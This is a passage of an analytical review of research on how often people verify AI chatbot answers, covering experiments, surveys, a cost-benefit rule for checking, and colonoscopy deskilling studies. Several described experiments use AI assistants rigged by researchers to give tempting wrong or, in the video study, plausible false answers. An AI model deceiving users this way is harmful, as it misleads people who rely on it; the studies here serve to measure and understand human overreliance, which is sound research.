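The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, with a small reward for accuracy. A chatbot's answer was on the page from the start, and participants could question the chatbot further, press a search button or use any other source. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. The chatbot wrote in a neutral style for about half of the participants and reworded the same answers warmly for the others, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

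Most of the 199 participants either checked every time or never did. For each of the six questions, 82 visited at least one page outside AI tools, while 63 did so for none. People checked about as often when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right (p = 0.92), which suggests they were not good at sensing errors. They checked more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject right answers.

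The participants described themselves as more selective than this. In written comments, 115 said that they checked depending on the case, for example when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people visited non-AI pages for some questions and not for others, so at least 61 of the 115 visited such pages for every question or for none. A few may have varied their use of other AI tools instead, and some may have judged all six questions hard enough to check. Still, it is risky to rely on staff's own accounts of how they decide when to check.

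If office workers behave similarly, the average rate of checking can be misleading. A rate of 50% could mean that every caseworker checks every second summary, or that half of the caseworkers check everything and the others nothing. Both offices would catch the same share of errors, but in the second, if the software leaves a claimant's letter out of a summary, whether anyone notices depends entirely on which caseworker gets her file.

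Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who checked. People with more trust were less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to find its mistakes. However, Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the six questions. Someone who had looked things up would have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, and might have reported low trust for that reason. So some of the link may exist because checking lowered trust.

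The warm tone had no measurable effect on checking, though the estimate was so imprecise that a fairly large effect in either direction remains possible. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if its tone was warm. Yazan and colleagues think that tone sways people when sources conflict and they don't know which to believe. This is plausible, and it would mean that a cue can do harm without reducing checking.

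I would not put much weight on the finding about tone yet. It was only moderately significant (p = 0.03), and the warm chatbot did not significantly reduce the number of right answers. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may pick another wrong one. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the experiment compared two levels of warmth. Blanchard and colleagues also list an experiment by Pak and colleagues (2025) in which a polite AI system made people less susceptible to invented answers. Politeness and warmth are different, but the two results show that a friendly manner does not always mislead people.

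Visiting more non-AI pages did not make participants more accurate either. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer is Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela. Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also puts Venezuela ahead, so a participant who checked there would have found support for the wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict, and a web search would probably help more on easier questions. On questions like this one, someone could check every answer and still catch few of the errors.

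Participants who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, so Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI tool to check the first. But the same people did no better on the questions where they used other tools more. People who consult several AI tools may already be good at this kind of task.

The chatbot always gave links with its answers, and the researchers had made sure the links worked, but these accounted for only about 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check preferred to search for themselves, though the search button may have encouraged this. Counting clicks on citations, as Kim and colleagues did, can therefore miss a lot of checking when people are free to look elsewhere.

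Participants probably checked more in the experiment than they would in an office. They had a search button in front of them, knew the researchers were tracking their browsing, and were paid to get the answers right. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they would have to install an extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### What people say about checking

The survey by Kelley and colleagues also included an open question about whether, why and how people check AI output. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always did, and 24 per cent said they rarely or never did.

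These figures look much better than the ones from the experiments, but "checking" can mean many things. Only 25 per cent of respondents mentioned comparing the output with another source, which verification requires. Others read it for grammar, tone or relevance. The 25 per cent is likely to be an underestimate, because some people who consult other sources may not have mentioned it. But people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, and nobody observed what these respondents did.

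Their reasons for checking were sensible. Many checked because they had seen AI systems make mistakes, including references to things that did not exist. Some checked when a client would see the result or when they were personally responsible for it, which suggests that accountability can motivate checking. Eleven per cent said they checked if something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who follow this rule can miss errors that are hard to spot. The purchasing officer's tidy report contains such an error.

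Respondents also had understandable reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for entertainment or other things that didn't matter much. Others trusted it because they thought it had access to the whole internet, or because they had found it accurate in the past. Several said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. One was using it "to be quick and that's an extra step". An office that bought AI software to save time has the same reason not to check.

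Professional researchers might seem the most likely people to check AI answers, since their work depends on accurate sources. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics think aloud while using AI tools for half an hour each on tasks from their own research, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The academics did not know beforehand that the study would look at verification, so they had less reason to exaggerate their checking than Yazan and colleagues' participants.

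Whether the academics verified something usually depended on several factors at once, and the tools often made checking harder. The academics could not always tell which sources an answer was based on, or whether it represented them faithfully. ChatGPT sometimes gave references in the text, sometimes only a list and sometimes none. ChatGPT and Perplexity also listed more sources than their answers referred to. None of the academics who used Google's Gemini tried its built-in double-check function.

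A sample of 16 can't show how common any of this is, but it adds an explanation that surveys of trust tend to miss. Checking takes effort, even for someone who wants to do it and knows how. An academic who can't tell which of ten listed papers supports a sentence may have to open all ten. If she gives up after two, her behaviour looks like misplaced trust, although she may trust the answer no more than before.

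### Has checking declined?

The cues affect trust and acceptance more consistently than they affect checking. Of the eight findings in the table, only the one on credible sources clearly supports the idea that people check less when an answer looks authoritative, and it is based on what people said they would do.

| Cue | Study | Effect on checking | Effect on trust or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
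| A finished product | Anthropic | Fewer fact checks visible in the chat, cause unclear | Not measured |
| An explanation | Kim and colleagues | Slightly fewer links opened, possibly by chance | More agreement with right and wrong answers |
| Real, relevant links | Kim and colleagues | Most people never opened one | Less agreement with wrong answers |
| References, valid or not | Li and Aral | More clicks and more time spent | More trust |
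| A disclaimer | German election experiment | No increase in intention to check | No finding |
| A highly credible source | German election experiment | Less intention to check | No finding |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Li and Aral | Fewer clicks and less time spent | Less trust |
| A warm tone | Yazan and colleagues | No measurable effect | More agreement with wrong answers |

These findings don't settle whether AI has made people check less than they used to. Most of these experiments gave every participant an AI answer, so they offer no comparison with whatever people relied on before. In a June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues concluded that researchers had not yet made this comparison for AI advisers backed by an organisation, such as a company's service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. Some writers expect regular users to hand over their judgement altogether, which they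 call "cognitive surrender". Blanchard and colleagues leave open how readily people accept unverified answers from organisation-backed advisers.

A few comparisons from other settings have mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with medical questions in which people with access to AI checked other sources less than people without it and got more answers wrong, though participants reported their own searching. They also cite an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT to choose between options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and chose just as well.

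Li and Aral's experiment suggests the opposite. Some participants saw the same texts presented as ordinary search results instead of AI answers. They clicked less and spent less time on the results than participants who knew that AI had written the text. They also trusted the text slightly more, though this difference did not hold up in one of the statistical checks. So the label "AI" seems to have made people look a little harder. However, the experiment shows only the effect of the label, not the effect of replacing ordinary search with AI answers, because the relabelled text was not a page of competing links.

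The best evidence of a change in behaviour is still Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, in which people opened fewer websites when Google put an AI answer above the results. But people can open fewer websites without verifying less. With a list of links, a person usually has to open a page to get an answer. If she opens one page, believes it and stops, she hasn't compared it with anything, so she verifies no less when she believes an AI summary instead.

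She has still lost something, because the summary contains only what the software selected. This matters for the oversight of information sources even if people verify as often as before, because those who rarely cross-check depend more on the one source they read.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues cite older research in which people were sceptical of what they found on the web but often did not verify it. If the rate of checking was already low before chatbots, it can't have fallen very far, and a study would need many participants to detect the change.

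A convincing test would randomly assign people to get either an AI answer or a list of links for the same questions. It would count how often each group consulted a second source after finding a first answer, and how often that led them to correct a mistake. Repeating the test with the same people some months later would show whether their checking changed with experience. Until someone does this, I think we can say that many people seldom check AI answers and open fewer pages when they get one, but not that AI reduces verification.

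Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents remembered checking AI answers carefully at first, then less and less as the answers kept turning out to be right. This is the nearest thing to evidence that checking declines over time, but it relies on people's memories. Some of them may have become too trusting, and others may have correctly noticed that the tools had become good enough for their needs.

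## Is it reasonable to check less as AI systems improve?

Some people told Kelley and colleagues that they checked less as the answers kept turning out right. That may have been sensible, because checking takes time and prevents fewer errors when a system is more reliable.

A simple cost-benefit rule states when a check is worth making. Check an answer when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error (the same *d* as in the catch rate), *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the average loss a check prevents.

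Suppose a purchasing officer uses an AI tool to find customs codes for imported goods. A wrong code costs £200 in charges and delays. Checking a code takes £4 worth of her time and catches 80 per cent of errors. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check saves an average of £16 (0.10 × 0.8 × £200), so she should check. If a new version is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a check saves an average of £1.60, so she shouldn't. Checking saves more than it costs only when the error rate is above 2.5 per cent.

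The table shows what happens over 1,000 answers. The total is the cost of checking plus £200 for each remaining error.

| Tool's error rate | Answers checked | Errors left | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 100 | £0 | £20,000 |
| 10% | All | 20 | £4,000 | £8,000 |
| 1% | None | 10 | £0 | £2,000 |
| 1% | All | 2 | £4,000 | £4,400 |

The better tool leaves 10 errors with no checking, while the worse tool leaves 20 even when a worker checks every answer. An auditor who looked only at how often staff checked would prefer the office using the worse tool, even though it has twice as many errors.

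Whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on how much an error costs. With the better tool, a check pays for itself once an error costs more than £500. If a wrongly refused benefit costs a claimant £5,000, a check is worth £40, and the error rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent before it made sense to stop checking. The same improvement in AI can therefore justify checking fewer customs codes without justifying any reduction in checks on benefit refusals.

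Whether it is reasonable to check less also depends on how easy checking is. Guan's annotators needed 31 seconds to check a claim against a whole document and 9 seconds with precise citations. If better citations cut the officer's costs in the same proportion, to about £1.16 per check, checking the better tool would again be worth the cost. Some improvements in AI systems can therefore justify more checking, although citations to the passages used wouldn't make it any easier to find what the tool left out.

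The rule leaves out some complications, such as the chance that the officer wrongly rejects a correct code, but the basic reasoning is sound. I don't think it is careless to check a reliable tool less when the stakes are low. The reasoning fails if she misjudges *p*, if somebody else bears the loss, or if skipping checks today makes her worse at checking later.

### Misjudging the error rate

The officer doesn't know *p*, so she has to estimate it from past experience and from the tool's answers. Answers that look authoritative can make the tool seem more accurate than it is.

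Suppose the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time but she believes the figure is 1 per cent, so she stops checking. Her mistake wastes £12,000, because 1,000 answers cost £20,000 instead of £8,000. If she checks every answer from a tool that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, she spends £4,400 instead of £2,000 and wastes £2,400. So when she can't tell which tool she has, she should check if there is more than a one-in-six chance that it is the worse one.

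People who don't check an AI's answers are slow to correct their estimate of its reliability. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) builds this into a computer simulation of people reading a mixture of human and AI answers. Each simulated user accepts, verifies or discards an answer, depending on trust, remaining effort and the stakes, and then updates their trust in that kind of source. A verified answer counts fully towards the update, but one accepted without verification counts only 0.3 times as much, because the user would notice only obvious failures.

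The simulated users also have limited effort, which recovers between sessions. With this limit they verified 34.5 per cent of answers, compared with 70.2 per cent without it. When they ran short, they accepted answers they would have preferred to verify. A check may therefore cost the purchasing officer more than £4 if it uses up attention she needs for a more important answer later in the day. Zerhoudi's model contains no observations of real people checking answers, and he assumed many of its key numbers, including an 80 per cent chance that a check judges an answer correctly. The model helps clarify the reasoning but can't show how much people should check.

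The officer could estimate *p* more cheaply by checking a random sample. Fifty checks would cost her £200. If the tool were wrong 10 per cent of the time, she would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding no errors. With the better tool, the chance would be about 67 per cent. Finding no errors is therefore fairly good evidence that she doesn't have the worse tool, provided that her checks do find 80 per cent of errors.

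An average error rate can also hide the cases that need attention. Suppose the better tool's ten errors all concern 100 unusual products, and it makes none on the other 900. Checking those 100 would cost £400 and prevent eight errors that would have cost £1,600, even though checking isn't worthwhile at the average error rate. She would need a way to identify these products in advance, such as a rule to check anything the company hasn't imported before. Waiting until an answer feels wrong is less promising, since Yazan and colleagues' participants checked about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

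### When somebody else bears the loss

The £200 is the total loss, but the officer may bear little of it. If her employer pays the charges and she suffers only embarrassment, which she would pay £20 to avoid, a check is worth just £1.60 to her even with the worse tool. The check still takes effort that she values at £4, so she has no selfish reason to make it, although it would save everyone combined £16.

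She could have enough reason to check even if she bore only part of the loss. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the check would be worthwhile for her if she stood to lose just over £50 herself. At 4 per cent, she would have to stand to lose more than £125, so a given amount of personal responsibility motivates less checking as the tool improves. A check would still be worth £6.40 overall at the lower rate.

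The gap between who saves time by checking less and who bears the mistakes is wider in public offices. If a caseworker signs a mistaken refusal, the claimant loses her income, and the caseworker may never hear about it. But the caseworker and her manager both notice the time saved, so the office may stop checking at a point that suits its staff but not the claimants.

Finding an error can also be unpleasant for the person who finds it, as Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. A doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so she may think it safer to agree. If so, a check is worth less to her than the rule suggests, because she may not act on what she finds.

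### Why skipping checks can make later checks worse

The calculations have kept *d* at 80 per cent. Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that it stays there in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may have become an inexperienced one. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more than ordinary skill.

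Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant once ran it by hand and can rely on what they learned then, but their successors will never have had that practice. She based her argument on earlier research and reported no experiment of her own.

If she is right, the rule can make skipping checks look reasonable to people who are out of practice because they skipped earlier ones. Suppose the officer's tool is wrong 4 per cent of the time. With *d* at 80 per cent, a check is worth £6.40 and the officer should make it. If *d* has fallen to 40 per cent because she is out of practice, a check is worth only £3.20, and under the rule she should skip it.

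A check can therefore be worth making for the practice. Suppose that her *d* has fallen to 40 per cent and an update then pushes the tool's error rate back up to 10 per cent. If she checks 1,000 answers, she will miss 60 errors instead of 20, at an extra cost of £8,000. She could have kept in practice by checking 100 answers from the better tool. Each check would have cost £4 and saved £1.60, so the 100 checks would have had a net cost of £240. Assuming they were enough to preserve her skill, they would have been worth making if the chance of such an update was above 3 per cent.

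Performance can also suffer long before anyone loses a skill. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and varied how much an expert system helped them choose a route, from no automation to full control by the system. When the system failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had worked by hand. They also had poorer *situation awareness*, meaning they perceived and understood less of what was going on. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

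Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely explanation was that participants had moved from actively working out the situation to passively receiving information about it. Participants could hardly have forgotten how to choose a route during one experiment. Similarly, a caseworker who reads only summaries may still know how to analyse a file, but if the tool fails halfway through a case, she has to start from the beginning.

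Even someone who checks every answer may miss a larger share of the errors as the system improves, because errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects, in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one image in ten contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up the search sooner.

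Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to pressing "no". When participants could correct their last response, the effect largely disappeared in their experiment. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. The researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

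The low-prevalence effect makes checking less productive, but it doesn't cancel out the benefit of a better system. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people searching a thousand images would miss 16 tools if one image in ten contained a tool, and three if one in a hundred did. However, a reviewer who catches 84 per cent of errors in a poor system can't be assumed to catch the same share in a good one.

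### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known evidence that using AI might reduce *d* comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get fewer cancers later.

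*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

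The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. This fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

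During the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. AI seems to have helped by that comparison, but the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they ever used the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because regular use of it could have lowered the doctors' performance in the comparison group. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that knowing this would require examining each trial's design, including whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI at all.

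An office could make the same mistake if it tests an AI tool by comparing caseworkers who are using it with the same caseworkers on a day when it is down. That comparison may measure how dependent they have become on the tool. A fair comparison would include their performance before the tool was introduced.

### Lost skill or something else?

The Polish study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because it had no comparison group of doctors or centres that never used AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tiredness from this extra work could explain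 the lower detection rate.

That is possible, but the doctors may have replaced screening examinations with diagnostic ones, in which case their total workload rose by much less. A change in the kinds of patients seems to me a more serious problem. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Zhou adds that they didn't report *withdrawal times*, which measure how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel. If the doctors hurried, they would have found less. The review *Augmentation or erosion* also mentions seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations.

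Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support.

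van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose "skill reallocation" as another explanation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure that the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. This need not be harmful as long as somebody keeps up the skills that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. It is a plausible account, but the study didn't measure what the doctors did with their attention, so there is no evidence that they used it better. In their reply, printed alongside the letter, the researchers described their own work as generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

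Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in the less experienced doctors' rate from the first period to the last.

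The two results conflict less than they seem to. When researchers measured the doctors' performance without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill.

The Norwegian and Polish results could also both be right. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish interval ran from 47 to 11 per cent lower. A fall of 15 or 20 per cent lies within both intervals, though the two studies counted different things. The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors are harder to interpret, because these doctors were still learning during the study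 and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A study from Japan is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because its doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed AI in half of the examination rooms at one centre and followed the results for three years. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the groups with and without AI were similar. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a harmful effect of AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

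In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancers about twice as often without AI as with it, as Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with small, harmless growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers and 16), that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and so were hard to overlook, and that differences between the patients were a likelier cause. I find the reply fairly convincing, but the exchange shows why a single figure for *d* can mislead, since a reviewer might find more trivial errors and fewer serious ones.

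One study suggests that performance is worse during regular use of AI, but there is little evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Whether a doctor has lost a habit or a skill makes no difference to the patient whose adenoma is missed, but it matters to an organisation deciding how much checking it can safely give up, because staff can resume a habit more quickly than they can relearn a skill.

All of this evidence concerns doctors looking at a screen, and the same percentages may not apply to people comparing a summary with its sources. The three colonoscopy studies also left out complete beginners, so they can't test Bainbridge's worry about people who have never done the job without the machine. That will soon be true of many caseworkers and purchasing officers who start work with AI tools already in place.

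## What do reviewers miss when the AI is wrong?

In ordinary office work, nobody can count the AI mistakes that reviewers miss, because a mistake becomes known only when somebody catches it. Researchers instead plant wrong answers and count the ones that reviewers accept. People in these experiments often accepted them, but did much better when they looked at the source themselves or quickly learned whether they had been right.

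### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The 1,372 participants completed 9,593 *trials*, each one person's attempt at one question.

The questions came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

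In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, while 238 could consult an AI assistant built into the survey. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short explanation. Participants could ignore or overrule the assistant.

People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. With the assistant available, they got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of about 14. The paper's abstract gives the loss as 15 points.

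When the assistant was set to be wrong, participants opened the chat on 53 per cent of questions and followed the wrong answer in 79.8 per cent of those cases. They therefore asked for and followed a wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all such questions. Across the three experiments, when people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, overruled it and answered correctly 19.7 per cent of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1 per cent of the time.

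Even the 42 per cent overstates the harm, because people without AI also got more than half of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. Someone who would have said "10 cents" anyway counts as having followed the AI if the chat also says "10 cents". The fall in accuracy is a better measure. It was 14 points across all questions, or about 27 points on the questions where people opened the chat, if the whole fall came from those.

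Access to the assistant also made people more confident: they rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. On questions without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent of cases) as without it (74.6 per cent). But hurried people who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one, or to run out of time, which also counted as a mistake. A reviewer with 58 seconds per item may have the same problem, because rejecting a bad draft helps only if she can work out what should replace it.

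Some participants in the third experiment got 20 cents and a lottery entry for every right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They overruled 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they requested from the assistant, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed the assistant slightly more often when it was right. Because the same people received both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

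| Share of questions answered correctly | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bottom row is less encouraging than the rise in overruling. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and by about 22 points when people had no AI. So people got better at the puzzles in general, but a wrong answer from the assistant still left them about 19 points less accurate than when they worked alone. Each participant answered only one question without AI in this experiment, so the no-AI figures are less precise. Averaged over the AI's right and wrong answers, the group given rewards and feedback got 63.3 per cent correct with the assistant, about the same as without it.

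### Surrender or reasonable trust?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They count it as surrender whenever a participant asked for the AI's answer and followed it when it was wrong, but they didn't observe how much participants thought. A participant who worked through the explanation and found it convincing therefore counts the same as one who copied the answer.

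Following the assistant may have been a reasonable choice. Participants had presumably used chatbots before and found them mostly right, and in the first two experiments nobody told them that this one was rigged. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right, so even an assistant that was right half the time was slightly more accurate than they were. With access to it, they got about 51 per cent right overall. A person who knew how often the assistant failed, but not on which questions, would still have had a reason to follow it. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, says that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

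People who trust a tool reasonably should trust it less once they see it fail. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how far people followed it in the fifth.

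When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. So people became wary only when they were told that the assistant had been wrong. Reading its arguments carefully was a poor substitute for this feedback, because arguments for true answers were no more persuasive than arguments for false ones, except among people who had been very confident of their original answer.

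This favours reasonable trust, but it is a problem for reviewers. A caseworker rarely learns that she has signed a mistaken refusal, so she is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

A reviewer can also admit that she can't tell whether an answer is right, and pass the case to someone who can. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made willingness to admit not knowing their main measure. Their 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could ask it for advice. Among participants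 who weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI were right 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for those without.

The advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing how often. The error rate therefore doesn't rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. Expecting good advice was not absurd, since more advanced models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly.

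Two of their other results are stronger evidence against the idea of reasonable trust. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have reached. And when Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, people asked the AI less often and were right more often, even though its advice was no better. Evidently, people could have doubted the AI more than they did without the payments. But someone who follows the cost-benefit rule would also make more effort when a mistake costs more.

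"Surrender" therefore describes what happened better than it explains why. People began with trust that was defensible given what they knew, and most couldn't see the failures that would have corrected it. Reasonable trust explains less well why their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 points among people with the assistant and about 20 points among people working alone. Reasonable trust also doesn't fully explain why participants who had rewards and feedback still followed 58 per cent of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the assistant, although seven questions gave them little time to learn.

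What an employer should do depends on which explanation is right. Telling staff to think harder won't help much if they are already thinking but don't know how often the tool fails.

### Answers that anyone could check in a minute

Puzzles have no source to consult, but in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), every answer was in a short video on the same screen. The 917 participants each answered nine questions over three rounds, giving 8,253 answers in total. The questions were about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. One group had only the videos. A second also had an honest AI assistant that could process them. A third had an assistant that answered honestly for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but false answers in the last.

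The honest assistant helped people answer more accurately and finish faster. Among people with longer videos who didn't watch the relevant part, about 50 per cent of answers were right without AI and 85 per cent with it. Even among those who did watch it, accuracy rose from 86.2 per cent without the assistant to 93.3 per cent with it.

When the assistant turned deceptive, accuracy fell to around 20 per cent on questions where people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. That was 29 points below the group without AI for short videos and 32 points below it for longer ones. Where people had watched the relevant part, accuracy fell by only 9 points for short videos and 5 for longer ones. Participants' average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5.

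These results support looking at the source, but they don't prove that watching accounted for the whole difference. People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general. Watching also didn't protect everyone, which suggests that a few participants believed the assistant over the video.

Few people used the video to check the assistant. With short videos, participants asked the AI and then watched the relevant part on 7.9 per cent of questions when it was honest and 15.7 per cent when it was deceptive. With longer videos, the figures were 9.9 and 13.8 per cent. So some people did become suspicious, and the deceptive assistant saved participants less time, perhaps because they stopped to check. But the short videos lasted less than a minute and the longer ones at most five, while a caseworker who doubts a summary may have to read fifty pages.

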